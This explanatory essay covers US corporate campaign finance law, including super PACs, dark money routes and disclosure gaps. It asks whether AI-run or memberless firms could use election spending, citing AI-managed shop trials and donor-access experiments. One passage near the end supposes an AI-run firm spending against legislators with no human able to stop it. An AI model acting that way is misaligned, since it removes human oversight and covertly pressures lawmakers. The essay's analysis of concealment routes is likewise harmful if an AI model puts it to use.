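# Corporate campaign money and whether AI-run firms could use it

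## Corporate campaign money and AI-run firms: the basic terms

Companies in the United States take part in elections by paying for advertisements, mailings and the groups that produce them. Since the Supreme Court decided *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* in 2010, companies have been allowed to spend as much of their own money as they like urging voters to elect or defeat a candidate, provided that they do not work with any candidate or party. They still may not give that money to a candidate for federal office.

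Lawmakers and judges made the rules on corporate campaign money for companies that people own and run. AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, now manage a few small shops. Some legal scholars argue that American company law already lets software control a company that has no human owner. What such a company could do in an election depends first on whether it is giving money or spending it.

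### Giving, spending and coordinating

Ridgeline Freight, an invented trucking company, wants Dana Ruiz to win a Senate seat. If Ridgeline gives her campaign a $3,000 check, it makes a contribution, which is money or anything else of value given to a candidate, a party or a political committee (a group that raises and spends money on elections). Lending the campaign a warehouse for its volunteers would also be a contribution. Federal law forbids both if Ridgeline uses its treasury money, meaning the company's own funds, not gifts from its owners or staff.

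Suppose instead that Ridgeline buys radio time for a spot that ends with "Vote for Ruiz", and plans the spot without communicating with her campaign or party. This is an independent expenditure, which means spending that openly urges a candidate's election or defeat and is not coordinated with any candidate or party. Ridgeline can spend any amount this way.

Suppose Ruiz's campaign manager calls Ridgeline before it buys the spot and explains which counties need it, and in which week. That is coordination, meaning cooperation with a campaign that makes outside spending legally count as a contribution. Ridgeline may no longer pay for the spot, even though the spot and its price are unchanged. Ridgeline's owner may still know Ruiz and play golf with her, but the two sides may not work together on the spending. Oddly, a company can spend without limit on the form of support that requires no contact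 with the candidate.

On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down the limits on what a party may spend in coordination with its own candidates (Martin and Totenberg, 2026, *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending*). The ruling did not give the same freedom to outside groups, including super PACs, which are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they stay independent of candidates.

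### The law up to 2009

The federal ban on corporate contributions is more than a century old. Richard Briffault, in *The Surprising Survival—So Far—of the Corporate Contribution Ban*, dates the first surge of corporate money to the late nineteenth century. Civil service reform had cut off the levies that parties collected from government employees, and the large new banking, railroad and oil companies had the cash to replace them and a stake in tariffs and regulation. In 1894 the corporate lawyer Elihu Root complained that such companies made contributions to put politicians in their debt, and that the politicians repaid them with votes in the legislature.

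The press reported that Theodore Roosevelt's 1904 campaign had taken more than a million dollars from corporate sources, around $35 million in 2024 money. In 1907 Congress passed the Tillman Act, which banned all corporations from contributing in federal elections. A 1925 law widened the ban from money to anything of value.

The ban on corporate *spending* came forty years after the Tillman Act, as a by-product of a dispute over labor unions. Congress had barred unions from contributing during the Second World War. The Congress of Industrial Organizations, a union federation, responded by setting up a separate committee, the CIO-PAC, which collected voluntary gifts from members and spent them rallying support for the Democrats instead of giving them to candidates. Congress regarded this as an evasion. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 made the union ban permanent, extended it to expenditures,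 and applied the same rule to corporations for the sake of parity.

The political action committee, or PAC, remained in use through these changes. A 1971 law confirmed that unions could run PACs and allowed companies to do so too. A corporate PAC can give a candidate at most $5,000 per election. The money comes from voluntary donations by people linked to the company, mainly its executives, administrative staff and shareholders. The company may pay the PAC's running costs and decide which candidates get the money, but none of its own treasury money may go to them.

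In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), which still provides the framework for campaign finance law, the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects both giving and spending, but protects spending more strongly. A donor who has reached a contribution limit can still say whatever she likes in her own name, so the limit restricts her speech only slightly. A large gift to an officeholder, however, may be made in exchange for official favors. The government may therefore cap contributions to prevent corruption or its appearance. The Court struck down caps on independent spending because they restrict the speech itself.

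*Buckley* left the 1947 ban on corporate spending in place. In 1982 the Court endorsed its defenders' argument that the corporate form carries legal advantages that let a company accumulate wealth, and that such wealth threatens elections in a way that an individual's does not. Congress tightened the ban in 2002 because companies and unions had been avoiding it with advertisements that praised or attacked a candidate without explicitly asking for a vote. At the end of 2009, a company could support a federal candidate through its PAC but could not use its treasury for contributions or election advertising. *Citizens United* ended the advertising ban a few weeks later. The contribution ban remains, and Briffault counts at least ten appellate decisions since 2010 that upheld the federal ban or a state's version of it, though he doubts that the ban will last.

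### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when laws or their enforcement are shaped to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. An industry can achieve this without influencing elections, for instance by hiring former officials or supplying technical knowledge that an agency relies on. Spending on elections is another way to do it, because the winners write the statutes, set the agencies' budgets and confirm many of their heads.

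Root's complaint describes one way campaign money might work, by creating a debt that the politician feels bound to repay. A company could also help elect somebody who already agrees with it, or let a sitting legislator worry about what it might spend against her. These mechanisms need different amounts of human contact, and much of the disagreement about AI-run firms is over which one matters most.

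In 1905 a New York legislative inquiry, the Armstrong Committee, found that the state's three major insurers had given hundreds of thousands of dollars to the Republican Party and its officeholders. According to Briffault, the executives used the money to push for laws that would make it harder for their own policyholders to sue them. Michael Siebecker, a law professor at the University of Denver, applies the same worry to AI in *Democracy, Discourse, and the Artificially Intelligent Corporation*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. He argues that companies already spend on politics to secure favorable regulation, often without disclosing it, and that AI would help them sway voters unnoticed.

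### What an AI-run firm would be

An AI-run firm is a company in which AI makes the main decisions, including political ones. In an AI-managed firm, humans still own the company, collect the profits and can dismiss the AI. Ridgeline would be an AI-managed firm if its shareholders replaced their chief executive with an AI agent and let it run everything. A memberless firm has no human owner or manager. Software controls it under its founding documents, and nobody inside the company has the authority to overrule the software.

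The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki notes in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that the law treats an algorithm as property, which can neither own property nor bind a human to a contract. The way around this is to put the software in charge of a legal entity that can do both. In American law the obvious candidate is the limited liability company, or LLC, which state law treats as a legal person. An LLC's owners are called members, and a private contract, the operating agreement, sets out who decides what. The organizers generally don't have to show that agreement to the state.

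Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, first described the construction in 2014. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, gives it four steps:

1. A human founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which the company will act as a particular software system determines.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC the equipment that the system runs on, along with any intellectual property in it.
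4. The founder withdraws, and the LLC has no members left.

The company can still own a house, sign a contract or file a lawsuit, and its operating agreement gives legal effect to the software's output. The software could be as simple as a program that brokers cloud storage. It would need a way to hire a lawyer, or a lawyer on retainer from the start, because a company that fails to answer a lawsuit loses by default. The state can regulate the company, sue it or seek to dissolve it, as it can with any other LLC.

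The fourth step is the problem, because more than twenty states base their LLC law on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model text under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern answers in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019) that this is only a default rule, which applies unless the operating agreement provides otherwise. New York's statute allows 180 days or any other period set in the agreement.

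Matthew Scherer, Bayern's most persistent critic, thinks courts would not allow this arrangement. New York defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", so on his reading a company that loses its last member stops being an LLC. He adds that a permanently ownerless company run by software is an absurd result that no legislature intended.

Bayern replies that definitions do not override working provisions, and that New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", while another section of the same statute expressly provides for a company without members. Virginia even lets people create an LLC before it has any members, so that it is ready when somebody needs it. Bayern also asks how the issue would ever reach a judge. Suppose a software-run LLC buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbors find out who the owner is eight months later, when the house is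 worth $390,000. It is hard to say what they could sue for, or who should get the house if they won.

The text of the statutes seems to favor Bayern's reading. But, as he acknowledges, a shelf company is meant to get an owner eventually, and a rule that lets founders change the length of a waiting period is weak evidence that a legislature meant the wait to last forever. How courts would rule is uncertain. Bayern's stronger point may be that only one state would need to allow permanently ownerless companies, because the other states defer to a company's home state on its internal affairs.

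Bayern also offers two fallback constructions that avoid an empty membership list. In one, the founder sets up companies A and B, makes each a member of the other, and withdraws from both. Each company is then the other's only member. LoPucki finds Bayern's reading of the memberless provisions questionable but accepts that this arrangement would work. The pair counts as a memberless firm in the sense used here, since no human owns or manages either company.

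The other construction keeps human members but makes them powerless. Bayern imagines 1,000 strangers, each paid a nominal sum to join, under an agreement that requires 990 of them to approve any change. Twenty of them are paid a little more to vote no on everything. Formally, this is an AI-managed firm with 1,000 human owners. Anyone who thinks a company's rights are really the rights of its members would have to say whether these people count.

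### From owning property to spending on elections

Bayern argues only that his companies could make contracts, own property, sue and be sued, and he says explicitly that his argument has nothing to do with constitutional rights. LoPucki extends the argument to politics.

LoPucki uses the term "algorithmic entity" for a company whose decisions an algorithm makes without human participation, once its human creator can no longer modify the algorithm. He says such an entity would have the same rights as any company, including rights to privacy and property and the rights "to speak freely, and to spend money on political campaigns". The Lifeboat Foundation's *Your Software Could Have More Rights Than You* quotes him as writing "perhaps even to spend money", but the published article has no "perhaps". The article offers little argument for the claim beyond a footnote to *Citizens United*. LoPucki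 assumes that a company controlled by an algorithm may do whatever any other company may do, but whether the constitutional right carries over in this way is open to dispute.

LoPucki is more careful about the practical side. An algorithmic entity could hire human agents to open bank accounts, meet customers and appear in court, so outsiders might find it almost impossible to tell from an ordinary company. He also lists reasons why someone would launch one and then give up control of it. For example, a dying person might trust software more than a foundation to spend a fortune faithfully on a chosen cause. He does not discuss election spending as such a cause, but nothing in the construction excludes it.

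### AI agents running shops in 2026

When LoPucki wrote, he put the price of a computer able to run a copy of Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, at $500,000 to $1 million. That cost is no longer a barrier. By the autumn of 2026, commercially available AI models were managing real shops, though on a small scale and at a loss.

The best-known trials come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents in real businesses. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) describes an early trial in which Andon and the AI developer Anthropic had an agent run a vending machine in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom. The agent ordered the stock and set the prices. The reporters talked it into giving away the entire inventory, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

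In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a boutique run by an agent named Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The founders gave Luna $100,000 and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the goods, prices, interior and logo, and it interviewed and hired the staff, but it scheduled nobody for the opening day. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that the founders signed the lease and helped with permits, and that the staff are formally employed and paid by Andon.

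The shop had lost $62,000 after four months. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which draws on New York Times reporting, says that Luna, the AI running the shop, approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, took the results as proof that businesses should not give AI full control. Slashdot was still relaying reports of losses in mid-September.

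Andon's café in Stockholm, run by an agent built on Google's Gemini, has had similarly mixed results. The agent arranged electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained an outdoor seating permit from a public authority. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports $5,700 in sales in the café's first weeks and more than $16,000 spent from a budget of $21,000.

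The boutique's website, Andon Market, advertises an "AI-owned" shop and carries a motto signed "Luna, Owner", although Luna legally owns nothing. The agent runs one outlet of a company whose human founders watch its messages and step in when they see fit, so the shop is not a full AI-managed firm either. None of these accounts mentions a political decision by an agent. None of these businesses is a memberless firm, which remains a theoretical construction. *In the Company of Robots* (Bayern, 2021) again presents the technique as something that existing law would permit.

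A company with losses like these could still buy political advertisements, because the money does not have to come from its earnings. For example, a founder could endow a memberless firm with a fortune before withdrawing.

People disagree about whether a company run by AI could use election money to shape the law as fully as a company run by people. Some say it could, because independent spending requires money and someone to sell the airtime, but no relationship with a politician. Others say it could not, because money changes policy mainly through people who meet, come to trust one another and trade favors, which a company without people cannot do. A third view is that the answer depends on who owns the company, because the right to spend belongs to the people who own it, and a company with no human owners has no such right.

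## The view that money needs no relationships: how a company spends on elections

To spend independently on an election, a company needs money, a decision to spend it and vendors to buy from, but it doesn't need a politician's involvement. People who think an AI-run firm could make full use of election money start from how few these requirements are. A company can have a bank account whoever runs it, AI can make the spending decision, and television stations, online platforms, printers and consultants sell to customers who pay.

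The agents in Andon Labs' shops have already hired staff and opened accounts with wholesalers, and booking airtime is arguably no harder. (Given their record as shopkeepers, the quality of the decision is another matter.)

The ban on coordination supports this view because it forbids executives who know a candidate from using the acquaintance to plan independent advertisements. A company that knows nobody gives up nothing by obeying it. The candidate can watch the advertisements and look up who paid for them, so the spending could influence her without a meeting if she is moved by gratitude or by worry about where the money will go next time. How politicians actually respond is a hard empirical question, so this part of the argument is much less certain than the legal part.

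### Why the law treats independent spending as harmless

Citizens United, a nonprofit, wanted to distribute a film attacking Hillary Clinton during the 2008 primaries, but as a corporation it faced two legal bans. According to the syllabus of the Supreme Court's *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), corporations and unions could not use treasury money to urge a vote for or against a candidate or to fund an "electioneering communication," which is roughly a broadcast that names a candidate shortly before an election. The Court struck down both bans by five votes to four.

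*Buckley* had allowed the government to limit campaign money in order to prevent corruption, and the Court's majority in 2010 took this to mean quid pro quo corruption, the exchange of an official act for money. Such an exchange needs some understanding between the two sides. Independent spending by definition happens without one, since the candidate does not arrange or control the advertisement, which may even hurt her. The majority concluded that such spending does not corrupt, whoever pays. It accepted that a big spender might gain influence or access (the chance to put a case to a legislator or senior aide), but held that neither amounts to corruption.

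Two months later a federal appeals court extended this reasoning from spending to giving. SpeechNow was a group that planned to raise money only for independent expenditures. In November 2007 it asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that enforces campaign finance law, whether the usual limits on gifts to political committees would apply to it. As the D.C. Circuit (2010) recounts, the agency had too few commissioners to issue an opinion, but its draft answer was yes. SpeechNow and five individuals sued.

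The judges took from *Citizens United* the premise that independent spending cannot corrupt a candidate. They reasoned that a gift to a group that only spends independently cannot corrupt her either, because she receives nothing to repay with a favor. Courthouse News quotes the court as finding "no corrupt 'quid'" in such spending. With no corruption to prevent, the government had no grounds for capping the gifts. The court upheld the registration and reporting requirements, as Campaign Legal Center's *Speechnow.org v. FEC* notes.

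These groups are now called super PACs. A company may give a super PAC any amount of its treasury money, but it may not give any of that money to the candidate. Companies with federal contracts may not give to super PACs either, though the law firm Covington considers that ban constitutionally doubtful.

Super PACs are often not very independent of the campaigns they support. Massoglia (2025), in *Dark Money Hit a Record High of $1.9 Billion*, points out that candidates' allies or former staff run many super PACs, that some share consultants with the campaigns, and that candidates help them raise money. This counts against the view that money needs no relationships. Human-run super PACs reduce the effect of the coordination rule by employing people who already know the campaign's thinking. An AI-run firm buying its own advertisements would have to guess at that thinking, but it could give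 its money to a super PAC that employs such people.

### How the source of the money disappears

The majority in *Citizens United* assumed that voters would be able to see who was paying. Eight of the nine justices upheld disclosure rules, as Petry (2026) points out in *Money in Politics Roundup*, so the Constitution is not the main reason so much of the money is hard to trace. Congress has never passed a law that would close the gaps in those rules.

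Dark money is election spending whose original source the public cannot see. It usually passes through a nonprofit or a shell company, most commonly a 501(c)(4), a tax-exempt "social welfare" organization named after a section of the tax code. A 501(c)(4) may take part in elections as long as this is not its main activity, and it generally does not have to name its donors.

Trade associations, which fall under section 501(c)(6), have the same privacy. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* (2026) gives the example of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include Meta, Microsoft and IBM. When the Chamber buys an advertisement, voters can see the Chamber's name but not which members paid for the ad.

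Both kinds of nonprofit file an annual tax return, Form 990, but the public version omits donors' names and tends to arrive too late to help voters. Campaign Legal Center (2021), a nonprofit that presses for stricter enforcement of campaign finance law, filed a complaint about Big Tent Project, a group that registered in Delaware the day after Bernie Sanders won the 2020 New Hampshire primary. The Center could find no record that the group had yet filed a return.

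A shell company is simpler still. Its owner registers a company that does no business, and the super PAC that takes its money reports the company's name instead of the owner's. Federal law forbids contributions in another person's name, so creating a company merely to pass on a gift is illegal, but outsiders have to discover the arrangement before they can challenge it. The watchdog group CREW invoked this rule against a chain of nonprofits and super PACs. Campaign Legal Center alleged that Ardleigh Impact Corporation, which registered in Delaware in 2023, had hidden the source of more than $2.5 million in gifts to six committees.

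Disclosure also depends on an advertisement's wording, timing and medium. A sponsor must report an advertisement that openly says "vote for" or "vote against". Massoglia explains that if the advertisement only criticizes a candidate, the sponsor generally has to report it only when it runs on television or radio within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. If it runs online, the sponsor does not have to report it, however close the election is.

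### Three ways to spend $10 million

Suppose that Ridgeline Freight, the fictional trucking company, has $10 million and wants to defeat Paul Hale, a fictional congressman whose bill would shorten truckers' working hours. The general election is on November 3, 2026.

**Direct advertising.** Ridgeline hires a media firm to make and place the advertisements. It deals with that firm and probably an election lawyer, but with nobody who holds or seeks office. The advertisements must state that Ridgeline paid for them. Ridgeline must also report its spending to the FEC, within 48 hours once it reaches $10,000, and within 24 hours for sums of $1,000 or more in the last 20 days before the election. Voters can therefore learn within days that a trucking company is attacking Hale. If Ridgeline drops the words "vote against", it can avoid the reports by advertising online or by ending its television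 campaign before September 4.

**A gift to a super PAC.** Ridgeline wires the money to a super PAC that already opposes Hale. It has to deal with the group's fundraiser or treasurer, and the group's consultants do the rest. The advertisements carry the super PAC's name, something like Citizens for Better Roads. Ridgeline's name appears in the super PAC's next regular report. If the money arrives by October 14, that report is due on October 22, twelve days before the vote. If it arrives a day later, the super PAC doesn't have to name Ridgeline until December 3.

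Real donors use this delay. Petry describes a new super PAC, Kentucky 4th PAC, that spent $6.5 million in the last weeks of a House primary and did not have to name its donors until after the vote. A super PAC also takes little time to set up. According to Campaign Legal Center's *Pop-Up Super PAC Illegally Concealed Political Ad Spending, CLC Alleges* (2026), Lead Left PAC spent more than $2.4 million on Democratic primaries in three states less than three weeks after it formed.

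**A gift to a nonprofit that funds a super PAC.** Ridgeline gives the money to a 501(c)(4) nonprofit that works closely with a super PAC and passes most of the money on to it. The super PAC reports the nonprofit as its donor, but the nonprofit does not report Ridgeline, so the public may never learn that a trucking company was involved. The nonprofit also benefits, because it might have to name some of its donors if it bought campaign advertisements itself.

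Ridgeline has to meet only the nonprofit's managers, but it has to trust them more than it would trust a media firm. If it orders them to forward the $10 million, the gift begins to look like a contribution in another's name. Ridgeline is safer giving without firm instructions and relying on the managers to understand what it wants. So the most secret route probably depends most on a relationship, though with a political operative rather than a politician.

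### The Leading the Future network

The AI industry's largest election network in 2026 combined a super PAC with a nonprofit. Humans funded and ran it, so it is evidence of how this kind of election spending works, but not of how an AI-run firm would behave.

Campaign Legal Center (2026) used federal filings to work out how the network is structured. The main super PAC, Leading the Future, formed on August 15, 2025. By the end of April 2026, it had reported no independent expenditures of its own but had sent $10 million each to American Mission, a super PAC that supports only Republicans, and Think Big, which supports only Democrats. With one affiliate for each party, the network can enter both parties' primaries without asking Democratic voters to trust a group that also helps elect Republicans. The network also includes Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that promotes the industry more broadly,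 reportedly in part by paying social media influencers.

Josh Vlasto, a former aide to Senator Chuck Schumer, and Zac Moffatt, Mitt Romney's former digital director, lead the network. Vlasto also helps lead Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC.

The main donors are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which gave $50 million, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who gave $12.5 million each. Perplexity, an AI search company, gave $100,000. Campaign Legal Center also lists $25 million each from Andreessen Horowitz's founders, Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz, which brings the total to the $125 million usually reported in the news.

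Public Citizen counted only $75.1 million in the federal data up to the end of March 2026. The $50 million gap equals the firm's own gift, so the higher total may count that money twice, under the firm's name and under its founders' names. Pledges could also have confused the totals. Massoglia (2025), in *Money in Politics Roundup*, reported that the Brockmans had committed $50 million. Brockman backed out of a further $25 million in September 2026, according to New York Times reporting relayed in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

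None of the donations in the complaint came from OpenAI itself, although Petry calls Think Big a super PAC funded by the company. OpenAI has tried to distance itself from its executives' politics.

The network's first major target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had co-written the state's AI law and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Think Big spent more than $8 million against him, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, and he lost. A rival group that favors more regulation, Public First Action, has raised $80 million, half of it from the AI developer Anthropic. Fortune (2026) put the two sides' combined spending on the Manhattan seat at $27 million. Petry found that both sides' advertisements discussed immigration, health care and other heated issues but did not mention AI. A company can spend this way without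 debating its own industry in public.

By late October, groups that want looser AI rules had spent about $36 million on federal candidates, and rival groups had spent about $25.6 million, according to UA.News' *Independent groups spend $3.1B on US congressional elections* (2026).

### The complaint about hidden payments

In May 2026, Campaign Legal Center asked the FEC to investigate where American Mission and Think Big were sending their money. About 94 percent of American Mission's spending had gone to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC, and about 97 percent of Think Big's had gone to Lantern Production Consultants LLC. Together, the payments totaled more than $10.5 million.

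Both companies registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025, and give a mail center in Nevada as their address. Neither has a website, and the Center found no clients for them outside the network. Yet Think Big's reports list Lantern as the provider of polling, research, television and digital advertising, direct mail, texting and several kinds of consulting, a range that a single new firm would rarely provide.

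Federal law requires a political committee to name anyone it pays more than $200 in a year. In 1983 the FEC told Walter Mondale's presidential campaign that it did not have to list everyone its media vendor paid. The vendor was separate from the campaign, bargained with it at arm's length and expected to have other clients. The Center argues that Summit Ridge and Lantern meet none of these conditions and exist to conceal who does the work. It cites the 1996 Senate campaign of Woody Jenkins, who paid a phone-bank company through his media vendor because the company had links to the white supremacist David Duke. The FEC treated that as a violation.

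The super PACs deny wrongdoing and say they complied with the law (Birnbaum 2026, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*). The Center's evidence is suggestive but circumstantial, and the Center acknowledges that public records do not show whether the two companies have employees. The law is also not fully settled. In 2022 three FEC commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint, partly because they thought a committee had to report its vendor's payments to others only when the vendor was a mere conduit. The FEC may not rule for some time, because it lost its quorum in May 2025 and lacked one at the end of June 2026.

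The dispute is over who received the money. The main donors' names are public, but the only payee on record for material that tens of thousands of voters saw or received was a company with a rented mailbox. If this arrangement is lawful, an AI-run firm could presumably use it too, and LoPucki expects outsiders to have trouble telling such a firm from an ordinary company.

### How much companies spend

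Disclosed corporate money has grown quickly in recent elections. Public Citizen, which campaigns to overturn *Citizens United*, tracks gifts of $5,000 or more from for-profit corporations to super PACs and similar committees. It counted $184.1 million for the 2022 midterms and $461 million for 2024. For the 2026 midterms, it had counted $517 million by the end of the year's first quarter and $646 million by the end of the second, according to its *New Report Exposes Unprecedented Corporate Spending in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026). Companies have given about $1.7 billion in disclosed money since 2010, more than a third of it in the unfinished 2026 cycle.

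Much of the $517 million came from a few industries: cryptocurrency companies had given $189 million, technology and AI companies $60 million, and online betting companies $46 million. For years, most companies seem to have made little use of their freedom to spend, at least as far as the records show.

Massoglia estimates dark money for 2024 at $1.9 billion, the best available figure. About $1.3 billion of it went from nonprofits and shell companies to super PACs. Another $242 million paid for television advertisements and $315 million for online ones, while groups reported to the FEC only $43 million in direct spending. She considers the total an underestimate because nobody can reliably track payments to influencers, unreported radio advertisements, or much of the advertising on streaming services.

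The last of those figures is far below the 2012 peak of about $309 million in direct dark money spending reported to the FEC. The Brennan Center's *Dark Money from Shadow Parties Is Booming in Congressional Elections* (2024) explains that the groups had largely stopped buying their own advertisements and were giving to super PACs instead.

The running totals differ as well. Massoglia gives at least $4.3 billion since 2010, while Truthout cites a $2.8 billion count by OpenSecrets, a research group that tracks political money. OpenSecrets made its count before most of the 2024 money arrived, which probably explains much of the difference.

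Some dark money comes from wealthy individuals rather than corporations, and nobody outside the groups knows how much. Adding the $1.9 billion to Public Citizen's $461 million for 2024 could also count some money twice, because a shell company's gift to a super PAC could appear in both figures.

### What *NRSC v. FEC* changed

On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what parties could spend in coordination with their candidates. That year's limits had ranged, depending on the state, from $65,300 to $130,600 for a House candidate and from $130,600 to about $4.1 million for a Senate candidate.

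The Supreme Court upheld limits on coordinated party expenditures in 2001, partly to stop donors from gaining undue influence over officeholders. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion overruled that decision. According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the government may now limit campaign money only to prevent quid pro quo corruption or its appearance, not to prevent undue influence.

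The 2001 decision had also rested on the worry that donors could use a party to get around the limit on gifts to a candidate. Kavanaugh wrote that other rules deal with this well enough. Donors still face limits on gifts to candidates and parties, gifts earmarked for a candidate count toward the donor's limit for that candidate, and parties must disclose their donors.

The law stays much the same for companies. They still may not give treasury money to a candidate or a national party, the limits on corporate PACs remain, and companies can still fund super PACs and nonprofits. The reasoning supports the view that money needs no relationships, because a cap on an AI-run firm's independent spending would be hard to defend on the grounds that the firm might gain influence.

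In practice, the effect could be the opposite. An individual can give a national party committee $44,300 a year, and considerably more by using all of the party's accounts, but can give a candidate only $3,500 per election. The party can now spend unlimited amounts on advertisements that the candidate helps to plan. Covington expects super PACs to lose some importance, because they still have to guess what a campaign needs. Ridgeline cannot give treasury money to the parties, whose share of campaign spending is growing, but its executives can write personal checks, an option that a memberless firm lacks because it has no executives.

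### What AI might add

AI could make parts of this work much cheaper. A program could write hundreds of versions of an advertisement, test each on a small group of voters, and move the budget to the versions that worked, several times a day. It could also choose which voters see which version and bid for the ad space. Siebecker worries that tools like these will help companies sway voters unnoticed.

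The documented uses in 2026 are cruder. Petry reports that the two groups that spent the most on the Kentucky House primary both ran advertisements with AI-generated images. One showed Representative Thomas Massie holding hands with two left-wing Democrats, and the other showed his opponent running away from a battlefield.

None of this favors AI-run firms in particular. A trucking company with a human board can rent the same models or hire a consultant who uses them. Leading the Future, which has human strategists, told Fox News that it would combine broadcast, cable, streaming, mail and text messages in a single plan (*Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*). AI does not make airtime cheaper either. If everyone has the tools, the richest spender still has the advantage, whether humans or software run the company.

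An AI-run firm might still decide differently from a human donor. Human donors can change their minds, and their colleagues and customers may object. Software with a fixed instruction to spend a fortune against certain legislators might never reconsider, and in a memberless firm nobody could stop it. That could make the firm's threats more believable than a human donor's. It could also make the firm less effective at politics if it kept attacking a legislator who had already met its demands.

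## The view that money works through people: experiments on donors and access

A legislator under attack from a memberless firm might be willing to change her bill, but she would first have to find out what change the firm wanted, and she probably couldn't learn that from its advertisements. The advertisements bought with AI money in the 2026 Manhattan primary did not mention AI, so a candidate could not have learned from them which clause of an AI law the donors disliked. People who think money works through people therefore argue that spending can make a legislator pay attention to a company, but somebody then has to explain what the company wants, answer her objections and come back when the wording changes.

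Much of what companies want is also too minor to raise in an election campaign. Ridgeline Freight might accept Paul Hale's bill on truckers' working hours if the time drivers spend waiting at a loading dock counted as rest. Few voters care about loading docks, so somebody has to raise the point with the right aide during the week the committee edits the bill.

Bribery law adds to the need for personal contact. Explicitly trading money for an official act is a crime, so a company and a legislator cannot make an enforceable bargain to do it. If they exchange favors at all, they must rely on hints and each other's past behavior. On this view, a company without people could spend as much as Ridgeline and get much less for it.

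### Paying for time

Political scientists spent decades looking for votes that donors had bought, and mostly failed to find them. Hall and Wayman's *Buying Time* (1990) argued that this research had concentrated on the wrong behavior. It held that contributions affect how much work a member puts into a bill more than how she votes, so researchers should look for their influence in committee, where members draft and amend bills, rather than on the House floor.

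Suppose Ridgeline's corporate PAC gives $5,000 to a committee member who already dislikes Hale's bill. Her vote was never in doubt, so a researcher who compares contributions with votes will conclude that the money did nothing. But she has dozens of other bills to deal with, and the gift might lead her to spend an afternoon on the loading-dock amendment. If contributions work like this, a company gains more by giving to its allies than to its opponents, who would be the most useful people to bribe.

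Hall and Wayman tested the idea on three House committees and found solid evidence that money influenced members' involvement. They also found that members responded more to organized business interests in their districts than to unorganized voters, even on prominent issues where the voters had strong preferences.

The theory makes sense only if legislators' time is scarce, and it is. *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices* (Liu 2022) cites a House commission from the late 1970s, which found that the average representative spent 1.1 percent of the working week meeting with interest groups. That is less than an hour even in an eighty-hour week. If donors want legislators to work for them in committee, they should also care who gets onto the committee. *How Do Interest Groups Seek Access to Committees?* (Fouirnaies and Hall 2016) argues that interest groups seek access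 to the people who make those assignments.

Ordinary records make it hard to tell whether money causes any of this. Ridgeline gives to legislators who like trucking companies, and they would probably meet Ridgeline anyway. The bias can also run the other way. If Ridgeline gives to doubtful legislators instead of its safe friends, the recipients may look less friendly than other legislators even though the money worked. A 2003 review of research on campaign money found that more than three quarters of that research was inconclusive or pointed in the opposite direction from the theory's prediction.

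### The CREDO Action experiment

The usual remedy is to assign the supposed cause at random, but researchers can't easily order people to donate. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman instead used people who had already donated and randomized whether congressional offices knew about the donations. This was the first randomized field experiment on the subject.

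They worked with CREDO Action, a liberal campaigning organization with about 3.5 million members. In the summer of 2013, CREDO wanted members of Congress to cosponsor a bill to ban a chemical. It approached all 192 House members of one party who had not yet cosponsored it. The team dropped one office because an employee had sent it a request meant for another, which left 191. In each district, about a dozen CREDO members who had donated to political campaigns agreed to attend a meeting.

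Kalla and Broockman sorted the offices into 64 groups of three, matching the legislators on ideology, environmental voting record, years in Congress and a few other characteristics. They then picked one office in each group at random. CREDO told that office that the people asking for a meeting were donors, and told the other two offices only that the people asking were constituents.

The two versions of the email differed by a few words. The subject line proposed a meeting with "local campaign donors" or "local constituents". The text introduced the attendees as "active political donors" or "concerned constituents", and later called them "donors" or "members". Both versions asked for half an hour with the member of Congress, in person or by phone, or failing that with the chief of staff, a legislative assistant or the local district director. CREDO wrote once more to offices that did not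 reply within three business days. Its employees answered questions from a prepared list so that they would not unknowingly favor offices that had received the donor version.

CREDO gave no names in advance and did not claim that the attendees had donated to the legislator. The attendees in both groups were donors, so the groups differed only in what the offices knew.

Before looking at results, the researchers ranked the possible outcomes by the seniority of the person who would attend. Two coders who did not know which email an office had received then sorted the offices into these ranks.

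| Most senior person offered | Offices told "constituents" | Offices told "donors" | p-value for this rank or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% | 0.07 |
| Chief of staff | 0.0% | 4.7% | 0.006 |
| Legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 3.1% | 6.2% | 0.005 |
| Legislative assistant or district director | 25.2% | 18.8% | 0.17 |
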